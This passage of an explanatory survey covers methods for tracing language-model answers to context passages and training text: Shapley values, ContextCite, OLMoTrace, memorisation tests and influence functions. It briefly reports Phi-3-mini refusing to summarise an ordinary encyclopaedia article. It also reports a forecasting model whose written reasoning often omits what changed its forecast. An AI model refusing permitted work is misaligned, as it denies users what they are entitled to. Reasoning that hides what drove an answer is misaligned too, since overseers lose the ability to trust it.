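With both passages present, removing either A or B alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. This is overdetermination, because either passage can be removed without making the answer less likely, but removing both lowers its probability by 0.8. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing one passage, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that neither passage mattered.

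Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which someone could add the passages. If A goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8, and B then adds nothing. If B goes in first, B gains 0.8 and A gains nothing. Each passage averages $(0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4$. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ passages,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

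where $f(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the context contains only the passages in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before passage $i$.

Adding or removing one of these two passages changes the probability by either 0.8 or nothing, never by 0.4. The 0.4 is each passage's share of the credit for their joint effect of 0.8. Shapley values are therefore a sensible way to avoid giving both passages zero credit, but they don't identify which passage the model used. If the model had copied "1931" from A without using B, the table could look the same, and B would still get 0.4.

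ContextCite would not give zeros here either, because its random removals sometimes take out both passages. If all four combinations come up equally often and the penalty is small enough to ignore, each passage gets a weight of about 2.2 in log-odds. But a linear formula can't fit this pattern. It predicts probabilities of 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, so it wrongly implies that losing one passage would make the answer less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail this way when many sources contain the same information, and suggest testing it on a few removals held back from the fitting.

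Even that safeguard may fail when there are more copies. If five passages give the year, a random removal takes out all five only once in 32 times, so a set of 32 runs has about a 36 per cent chance of never removing them all together. Every run then gives 0.9 and every passage scores zero. A few extra test runs would probably miss the drop too. The Shapley value would be 0.16 for each of the five.

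In real text, a segment can also be quite useful alone but barely needed when other relevant segments are present. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant segments of text. When they kept only the segment that ContextCite scored highest, the model retained 57 per cent of the accuracy it had gained from the full context. When they removed that segment and kept the other five, the model lost only 7 per cent of the gain.

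Exact Shapley values soon take too much computation because they require the probability for every possible subset of passages, which means 1,024 subsets for ten passages and over a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies them to retrieved documents, describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. The usual alternative is to sample some of the orderings of the passages at random.

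Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use Shapley scores to choose which sentences to keep in a long context. In an example they constructed, two sentences state that the standard dose of a drug is now 8 mg, and two others name the officer who issued the change. Leave-one-out gives these four sentences scores between −0.1 and 0.1, while their Shapley scores run from 0.5 to 0.8. A sentence about the old dose being rescinded, which no other sentence duplicates, scores 1.2 with leave-one-out and 1.3 with Shapley.

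However, Chen and colleagues computed these numbers from the output of a separate small network, not from a language model's answer. They trained the network to rank sentences that people had marked as supporting evidence above the rest, so the scores measure support, even though the method was designed to measure contribution. The advantage of Shapley scores over leave-one-out also nearly vanished on ordinary data. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, Shapley scores ranked a supporting sentence above a distractor 78.4 per cent of the time and leave-one-out 77.9 per cent. On the web-search collection MS MARCO, the two were almost identical.

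### When the model already knows the answer

Unlike the library question, some questions can be answered by the model without help. For example, if the question is what the capital of Germany is and passages A and B both say "Berlin", the probability of "Berlin" might be 0.9 with both passages, either one or neither. Removing one or both passages then changes nothing. Adding them in any order also changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 0, and ContextCite would fit a flat line with zero weights. In practice, a passage that confirms the answer would probably raise its probability a little, so the scores would be small instead of exactly zero.

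As in the removal test of Zhou and colleagues, a zero score doesn't prove that a passage went unused. The model may have copied "Berlin" from passage A even if it could have produced the same answer from its weights without the passages.

Some evidence suggests that models use passages even for facts they have already stored. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) used causal tracing, in which experimenters scramble part of the input and then restore internal activations one place at a time to see which bring the answer back. In Llama-2 7B, restoring activations at the subject of the question, where the model seems to retrieve stored facts, had an average effect of 0.2 without context and 0.0375 with it. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters scrambled the whole context when there was one, but only the subject when there was not. *Quantifying reliance on external information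 over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) extended the work to more than 1,200 prompts and found information flowing from where the answer appears in the context to where the model generates it.

The value-swap test of Abbas and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since Qwen2.5-7B usually followed an altered passage even when it could produce the original value from memory. They also tested whether removal scores could distinguish claims that followed the passages from those that came from memory. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, and leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. They suggest that removing a passage doesn't test the same thing as altering it, because removal weakens the support for every candidate answer at once and doesn't force a choice between the value in the passage and the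 value in memory.

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues studied the problem by teaching models the relevant facts and comparing the scores before and after. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. This raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions without any context from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent. For each of 1,987 questions, they then assembled six segments of text, three from the documents used in fine-tuning and three from documents left out of it.

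They ran ContextCite and three other attribution methods on the models before and after fine-tuning. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out effects. TracLLM repeatedly halves the context and continues with the halves that score highest. TokenShapley computes Shapley-style scores from the similarity of internal representations. The table shows how closely each method's rankings of the segments before and after fine-tuning agree. Identical rankings would score 1, and agreement near the top of the list counts most.

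| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33 on this measure, so several of these figures are barely better than chance. Some of the instability may be unrelated to the new knowledge, because any fine-tuning could reorder segments with nearly tied scores. But the scores from the three methods that rely on the probability of the response also shifted lower after fine-tuning, as the Berlin example would predict, while TokenShapley's hardly changed.

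Trinh and colleagues regard this fall in the score as a failure, arguing that a segment that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model also has the knowledge in its weights. That seems right if the score is meant to show which text contains the relevant knowledge, but a score meant to show dependence should fall, because a model that has learned the material depends less on being given it. Someone who mistakes a measure of dependence for a measure of relevance may discard a low-scoring passage that a reader would need to check the answer.

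They also adapted the four methods to label each segment as knowledge from the context or from the weights. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test is harsh because the correct label records which collection a segment came from, and a model can read a segment from the context even if it saw that segment in training. Still, these results don't support using low scores to identify what a model already knew.

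### Dependence on a passage and use of it

A high score is much more informative than a zero. It shows that the answer depended on the passage, meaning that removing only that passage makes the answer less likely. If the passage also supports the statement, citing it meets both parts of the definition of a faithful citation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources for its own answer and asked whether they supported it. The model judged the correctness of its answers substantially better this way than when it was given the whole context.

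The score doesn't show how the model used the passage. A passage might supply a fact, settle what an ambiguous question refers to, or contain an instruction that the model follows, and all of these can produce the same fall in probability. In one of the ContextCite experiments, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an encyclopaedia article about Tupper Lake, New York. The method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about Roger Allen LaPorte, a protester against the Vietnam War who set himself on fire. The refusal did depend on that sentence, but the sentence contains no instruction to refuse. Explaining the refusal would require knowing what the model had learned in training to do with such material, and how the sentence triggered that behaviour.

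Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might show what role a passage played. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. It receives a question with a set of retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of an original and an altered prompt. For each pair they measured how far the stated probability moved, averaged over three runs, and how much more the wording of the reasoning changed than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt.

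The two changes were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215. In 460 pairs, removing the article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader comparing the two texts would have seen little sign that the article mattered.

Noise probably accounts for part of this. Three runs give only a rough average, so some of the larger forecast shifts may be accidental, which would weaken any correlation. The measure of reasoning compares words and character strings, so it would barely change if "likely" became "unlikely". The model's reasoning also showed an article's influence much more openly when Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article instead of removing a real one. On 81 per cent of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and mentioned the article. It adopted the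 evidence without mentioning the article on only 12 questions.

They also trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether a forecast is correct. In the 107 cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning did not, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5 per cent of the time. Removing the article had therefore changed the model's activations in a way that the written reasoning didn't show. But the probe gives only a single number, its estimate of correctness, so it can't distinguish an article that supplied the key fact from one that merely made the model more confident.

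## Matching model outputs to training text

A removal test for training documents requires retraining the model, which takes far too much computation to do for every answer. Searching the training data for text that resembles the answer is much easier. This requires only the answer and a copy of the training data, though few developers release that data.

### How OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens

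OLMoTrace is a public tool that the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it as the first system to trace a model's outputs to trillions of tokens of training data in real time. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data amount to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The software works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest spans of the answer that occur verbatim in the training data. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
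2. It keeps the rarest spans, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the answer as the query, and colours them by relevance.

To judge rarity, the software multiplies together each token's share of the training data:

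$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_i p(t_i)$$

The formula gives low values to long spans and spans with unusual words. But it ignores how often the words occur together, so a licence notice that appears in thousands of documents can also count as rare.

The search is fast because the developers sort the training data in advance. They list every position in the data, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match that begins at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the answer from that word onwards would fall in the list. Entries whose text begins alike are next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries.

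Each step of the search halves what is left to search, so about 40 steps are enough. Each step takes two disk reads, and the index has twelve parts, so each token of the answer needs 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. The disks can perform 80,000 reads a second, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

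### What a match shows about a calculation

Liu, Blanton and colleagues offer the tool to help users understand language models' behaviour through their training data. They also warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence supporting it. These two statements are consistent only if the matches are a starting point for investigation. The method relies on the assumption that training text sharing words with an output probably influenced it, and their evaluation covers only speed and relevance. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3, but a document can be on the right topic without having affected the answer.

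One of their examples makes the gap clear. OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose four things from ten:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

OLMoTrace found this calculation verbatim in the post-training data, the examples developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. Liu, Blanton and colleagues say such matches help people understand how models learned arithmetic.

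The match shows that the model could have memorised the line. But a model that calculated the answer would write the same thing, because the notation is standard and any correct method gives 210. The model might also have memorised the value 210 from another source and written the formula around it.

One could test this by setting similar problems whose solutions don't occur in the training data. If the model did equally well on those, memorised lines alone would not explain its success. Finding out how it got from 10 and 4 to 210 would still require experiments on its internals, like those researchers have run on addition.

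### When a match is evidence of a cause

Some matches, such as long verbatim passages, are much better evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that if a model can reproduce such a passage, the information must be in its weights, because it couldn't be anywhere else. This is convincing as long as the prompt didn't supply the passage and the model couldn't have guessed it.

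In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) check for both problems by running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. When they told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat a passage, it copied training text and unseen text equally often, so the copying wasn't evidence of memorisation. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a given quotation. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

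A further experiment measured how much the length of a match matters. OLMo 2 32B received the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the latter came from a single match that turned out to involve text from the training data.

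Cooper and colleagues studied whole books by comparing a book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a newer one by the same author. They computed the probability that the model would continue each 50-token extract with exactly the next 50 tokens, and set the threshold at the highest probability for any passage in the newer book. They first had to remove quotations of older work from the newer book, because the model could have seen them in training. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very probably seen.

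The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. Even the highest corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 for each of the 50 tokens, which is plausible for text that is merely easy to predict. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded their threshold, but almost nothing in *Killer Instinct* did. Most of what the model had memorised would practically never appear in an answer, and only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

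A long match can show that training on some text caused the output, but it doesn't necessarily show which document was responsible. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They found 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete from the first, deleted those passages from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. When they also deleted passages that matched only approximately, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

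Near-copies in the training text explained many of the surviving completions. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having been trained on the passage. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, which completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences even though none appeared verbatim in its training data.

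Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of what is "in" a training set, based on shared runs of tokens, is inadequate. Cooper and colleagues object to the further inference that verbatim output is unreliable evidence of memorisation, since a model that has seen near-copies of a text has in effect seen the text. Both points seem right. The output in the retraining experiments was overdetermined, because near-copies were enough to produce the passage even after it was deleted from the training data.

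In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) traced 200,000 outputs of three open models with their own version of OLMoTrace's matching procedure. When they gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training document, 9.0 to 13.6 per cent of its continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens. But only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document, so most of the long matches were with other documents.

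When OLMo 3 generated text without a prompt, 41.4 per cent of its outputs contained a long match to its training data, mostly to coding exercises and other code. For Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, the long matches were mostly licences, code and templated pages. Such text often occurs in dozens of documents, but 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long span that occurred only once in its training data.

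Those single occurrences are the best candidates for tracing an output to a particular document, provided the data contain no near-copies. A match is strong evidence that the training text caused the output when the matching text is long, hard to predict, absent from the prompt and found in few documents. Short matches are much weaker evidence. Barmina and colleagues found that ordinary sentences that did not occur whole in the training data still shared runs averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens with it.

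Widely known facts are also hard to trace. Many training documents probably name Germany's capital. OLMoTrace would show at most ten of them, and the model's answer is unlikely to have depended on any single document.

### Copied words in moral judgements

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used this kind of matching to study how training data shape moral reasoning. They gave OLMo-2-32B moral dilemmas, asked it to reason step by step before deciding, and traced 26,382 of its English responses. They report that about 3.1 per cent of the tokens overlapped with retrieved training text. Of the matched tokens, 86 per cent were in the intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in the explanation, and about 1 per cent in the decision. The overlap was the same for correct and incorrect responses.

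These figures are weak evidence for their conclusion that the model draws general patterns from varied training text and does not reproduce memorised judgements, though the conclusion may be true. A verdict such as "permissible" is very short, so it could account for only a small share of the matched tokens. OLMoTrace also discards all but the rarest spans, so a common word would rarely appear among the matches even if the model had memorised the verdict. The same filter keeps the overall figure low, and exact matching can't detect a judgement that the model has reworded.

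Some of the matches have little to do with moral knowledge. Farid and colleagues found that some matched spans repeated the prompt and others belonged to the required output format, such as field names and "Step 1:". The search retrieved one page, a chapter on ethical decision-making from a management textbook, 10,923 times, more than any other. The researchers caution that frequent matches to a website are not evidence that it shaped the model's judgements, and that matches in general don't establish what caused those judgements.

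### When the words change

Exact matching also misses text that a model has copied and adapted. This is common in programming, where a model may reproduce a published function but rename its variables to suit the user's project. If the original loops over `customers` and the copy loops over `patients`, the match breaks wherever the name occurs. The remaining matches are short fragments, such as the opening of a loop, that many other programs share.

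In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well altered code can be traced to its source. They cut fragments from known programs, gave each frequently used word a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random string, and tried to find the original among 100,000 programs. Their own method uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar programs, then ranks them with Winnowing, a plagiarism-detection technique that compares sets of short character sequences and so doesn't need one unbroken match.

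Each score below is the average of one divided by the rank of the true source, so a method that always ranked the true source first would score 100 per cent.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Method of Gurioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace does better than the new method on very short fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable, but much worse on longer ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the OLMoTrace scores are for adapted code, while the new method's scores seem to come from a test that adapted only half the fragments. But the new method loses only about four points when the chance of replacement rises from 10 to 60 per cent, so the difference in testing is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

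The experiment tests whether a method can find a fragment's known source after small changes. The fragments came from the collection itself, not from a language model, so the experiment can't show that a model copied anything. Gurioli and colleagues say that their method does not establish that a similarity results from memorisation.

### Matching by learned similarity

The neural network in that method is an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. It is trained to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. To search a collection, the software computes a vector for every document in advance, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Because the comparison doesn't depend on exact words, it can find paraphrases. It can also return documents on the right topic that don't contain the relevant fact.

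Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to separate documents that support an answer from ones that merely resemble it. They created FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about invented people, places and things, along with three kinds of variant:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in different words.
- Other variants put the facts needed to answer the test questions into a new setting.
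- "Anti-documents" keep the topic and much of the wording of the original but delete or change those facts.

Researchers continued training nine open models on the FakeWiki text, then asked them questions about the articles. For each answer, a method ranked the documents and succeeded if the top ten included the right article or a variant with the right facts, but not if it included only an anti-document.

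Their main method is a small network that scores how well a document $D$ fits a response $r$. Its training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(r, D^+)}}{e^{s(r, D^+)} + \sum_{D^-} e^{s(r, D^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $D^+$ is a document that supports the response and each $D^-$ is one that doesn't. The loss is small when the supporting document scores well above the rest. Since the $D^-$ include anti-documents, the network can't do well by recognising the topic alone. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the others.

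Another method needs no such training. It averages the model's internal activations while the model processes a document, compares that average with a vector for the words of the answer, and combines the result with ordinary text similarity. The table gives the share of answers for which each method succeeded, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best of eleven existing methods | Activations and text similarity | Trained network |
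|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced by a code | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The trained network is clearly better than the eleven existing methods, though most of them had no training on FakeWiki. Li and colleagues compared it with the best existing method for each model and form of question, which if anything favours the existing methods. But the eleven don't include BM25, which might do well when a question contains an invented name. No method works well on indirect questions.

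FakeWiki provides better evidence of causation than most similarity searches do. Its facts are invented, so a model that states one correctly almost certainly learned it from this text. But the models trained on several versions of each article, and the scoring accepts any version that contains the facts, so a success doesn't show which version the model learned the fact from. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, not a definitive claim about what caused the output.

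Other projects give similarity searches names that more strongly suggest causation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface with a feature called "Influence Tracing", which retrieves the training documents most similar to the user's prompt. Because the search uses the prompt and not the answer, it would return the same documents whatever the model wrote.

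Even a model built to be interpretable can have this limitation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B. Before predicting a word, this model passes its internal representation through a layer of concepts, many of which have human-readable labels. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder, so the software can compute how much each concept added.

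The model's developers also offer training data attribution, which they define as finding the most influential training examples. The software averages the model's internal representation of a piece of output, and a small network converts this average into the vector format of a separate encoder, which has already indexed the training data. The software then returns the pieces of training text whose vectors are nearest.

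Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the training-text scores, unlike the concept scores, don't come from the model's own computation. They call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and chose it because influence functions would take too much computation at this scale. Steerling's concept scores and its list of similar training texts therefore need to be interpreted separately, even though the developers present both as attributions of the same output.

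## What influence functions estimate

Matching text can suggest which training documents to investigate. An influence function estimates the causal effect of one of those documents, meaning how an answer would change if the developers removed it and retrained the model. It estimates this leave-one-out effect from gradients, without any retraining. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to modern machine learning.

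Their approach treats removing a document as the end point of gradually reducing its importance. In theory, training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ documents:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Each document counts for $1/n$ of this average. Suppose the share of one document, $z$, changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the document completely. The formula follows in four steps:

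1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights $\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the new weights differ from the old ones by only a small amount $\Delta$. Over so short a distance the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, this gives $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$. The approximation ignores any change in the document's own gradient.
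3. Solving for the change in the weights gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$, and putting in $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives $\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on the query $q$, the answer under study, turns the change in the weights into a change in that loss:

$$\text{change in } L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

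A positive result means that the model would find the answer less probable without the document, so the document helped to produce it.

The document's gradient, on the right, measures how strongly and in which direction training on the document would change the weights. It is small if the model already predicts the document almost perfectly. The query's gradient, on the left, shows which changes in the weights would affect the answer. A document that would change only weights irrelevant to the answer gets a score of zero.

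The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move in response to the pull. The same pull moves them less in directions where the training loss on the other documents rises steeply, and further in flatter directions. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian for a simple model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, every seven in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a seven, but many actually made it worse.

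In another experiment, they used influence scores to find the cause of a model's errors. They trained the model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They had removed all but four of the children under ten from this data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model misjudged many of the children it was tested on. For one such error, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

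### A model with one parameter

The formula is easiest to check on a model with a single parameter, $\theta$. If the loss on a data point $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the mean of the data minimises the average loss. For the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the trained value of $\theta$ is 4. Removing the 10 and retraining gives 2, the mean of the remaining points.

To get the influence estimate, take the gradient of the loss on 10, which is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the inverse Hessian is also 1. The output of interest is the value of the model itself, so the gradient on the query side is 1 too. The estimated change is

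$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5,$$

which puts the new value at 2.5 instead of 2.

The error comes from the approximation in step 2. The 10 pulls the model upwards but, like every data point, it also adds to the curvature, which determines how far a given pull moves the model. Removing the 10 takes away both its pull and a quarter of the curvature. The formula accounts for the lost pull but still uses the full curvature of 1. With the remaining curvature of 3/4, the change is $-1.5 / 0.75 = -2$, the correct value.

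The exact value for any $\epsilon$ is

$$\theta_\epsilon = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}.$$

This is a curve, and the influence estimate follows its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$ out to $\epsilon = -1/4$. With $n$ data points, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with a million points this error would be one part in a million. Language models have enough training documents to make this error small, but influence estimates for them have other errors that are much larger.

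### Approximations for language models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have $10^{18}$ entries. It may also have no inverse if training stopped before reaching a minimum. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). They then add a small constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry, a step called damping, which guarantees that an inverse exists.

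Even this matrix is far too large to compute for a language model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe several ways to simplify it further:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature. It scores a document by how closely its gradient lines up with the query's.
- **TrackStar** measures which directions are common among the gradients of many documents and queries, and gives those directions less weight.
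- **K-FAC** handles each layer of the network separately. The gradient for a layer's weights combines the signals entering the layer with the gradients at its output. K-FAC treats these two as independent, which lets it approximate the layer's curvature with two small matrices, $A$ and $S$, and invert each of them alone.
- **EK-FAC** keeps the main directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them directly.

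A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that matrix using two small matrices with about 34 million entries in total.

EK-FAC made it possible to use influence functions on large language models. Before 2023, the largest models studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. To reduce the work of computing gradients for the training documents, they used keyword similarity to narrow down the candidates and processed dozens of queries together.

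They found that a small fraction of the training text accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but that this fraction still contained many passages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the work, the influence of any one passage was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were not reciting individual training examples. In larger models, the most influential passages were also related to the output in more abstract ways.

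Grosse and colleagues describe several limits to these results. They could search only part of the training data, and their calculations included only the weights in each model's multilayer perceptron layers. Some of the outputs came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence calculations used pretrained models. They also checked their scores against a quantity that some of the same researchers had proposed the year before, rather than against retraining.

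### What the formula tracks in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reaches that point. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can meet both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the formula's estimates for it closely matched the results of actual retraining. Neural networks meet neither condition, because many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

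Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting discrepancy into five parts:

- Retraining begins from the original random weights, but the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated new weights close to the old ones.
- If the original training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing document.
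- The formula follows a straight line where the true response is curved, as in the example of the mean.
- Software can only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

The last two are errors in the calculation, and they turned out to be small. Most of the discrepancy came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a good estimate of a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises

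$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights at the point where training stopped. $D_i$ measures how far the model's prediction for training example $i$ has moved since then. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the document $z$, and the last one penalises large changes to the weights. The formula therefore estimates what would happen if someone took the finished model and made it slightly worse at predicting one document, while keeping its other predictions and its weights almost the same. A model that had never trained on the document could be quite different.

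To compare the two, Bae and colleagues trained five image classifiers and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between the change in test loss that the formula predicted and the change they measured in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
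| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are rough because each network had only 20 removals, but the formula was clearly useless for predicting the results of retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network, but they continued training from the existing weights and tested only the 100 examples with the highest predicted influence.

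Bae and colleagues argue that the substitute quantity is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also point out that the effect of longer training is a nuisance in the retraining experiment, so the formula may be the better measure in that respect. Both arguments are reasonable for cleaning up a dataset, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether a model would have learned a fact without a particular document. Grosse and colleagues expected their scores to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits during training, because the estimate applies only near the finished weights.

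### One dataset, many models

The results of retraining depend partly on chance. The software sets the initial weights at random and shuffles the documents, so training twice on identical data produces two different models. If someone removes a document and retrains once, part of the difference between the original and retrained models will be due to the new random choices.

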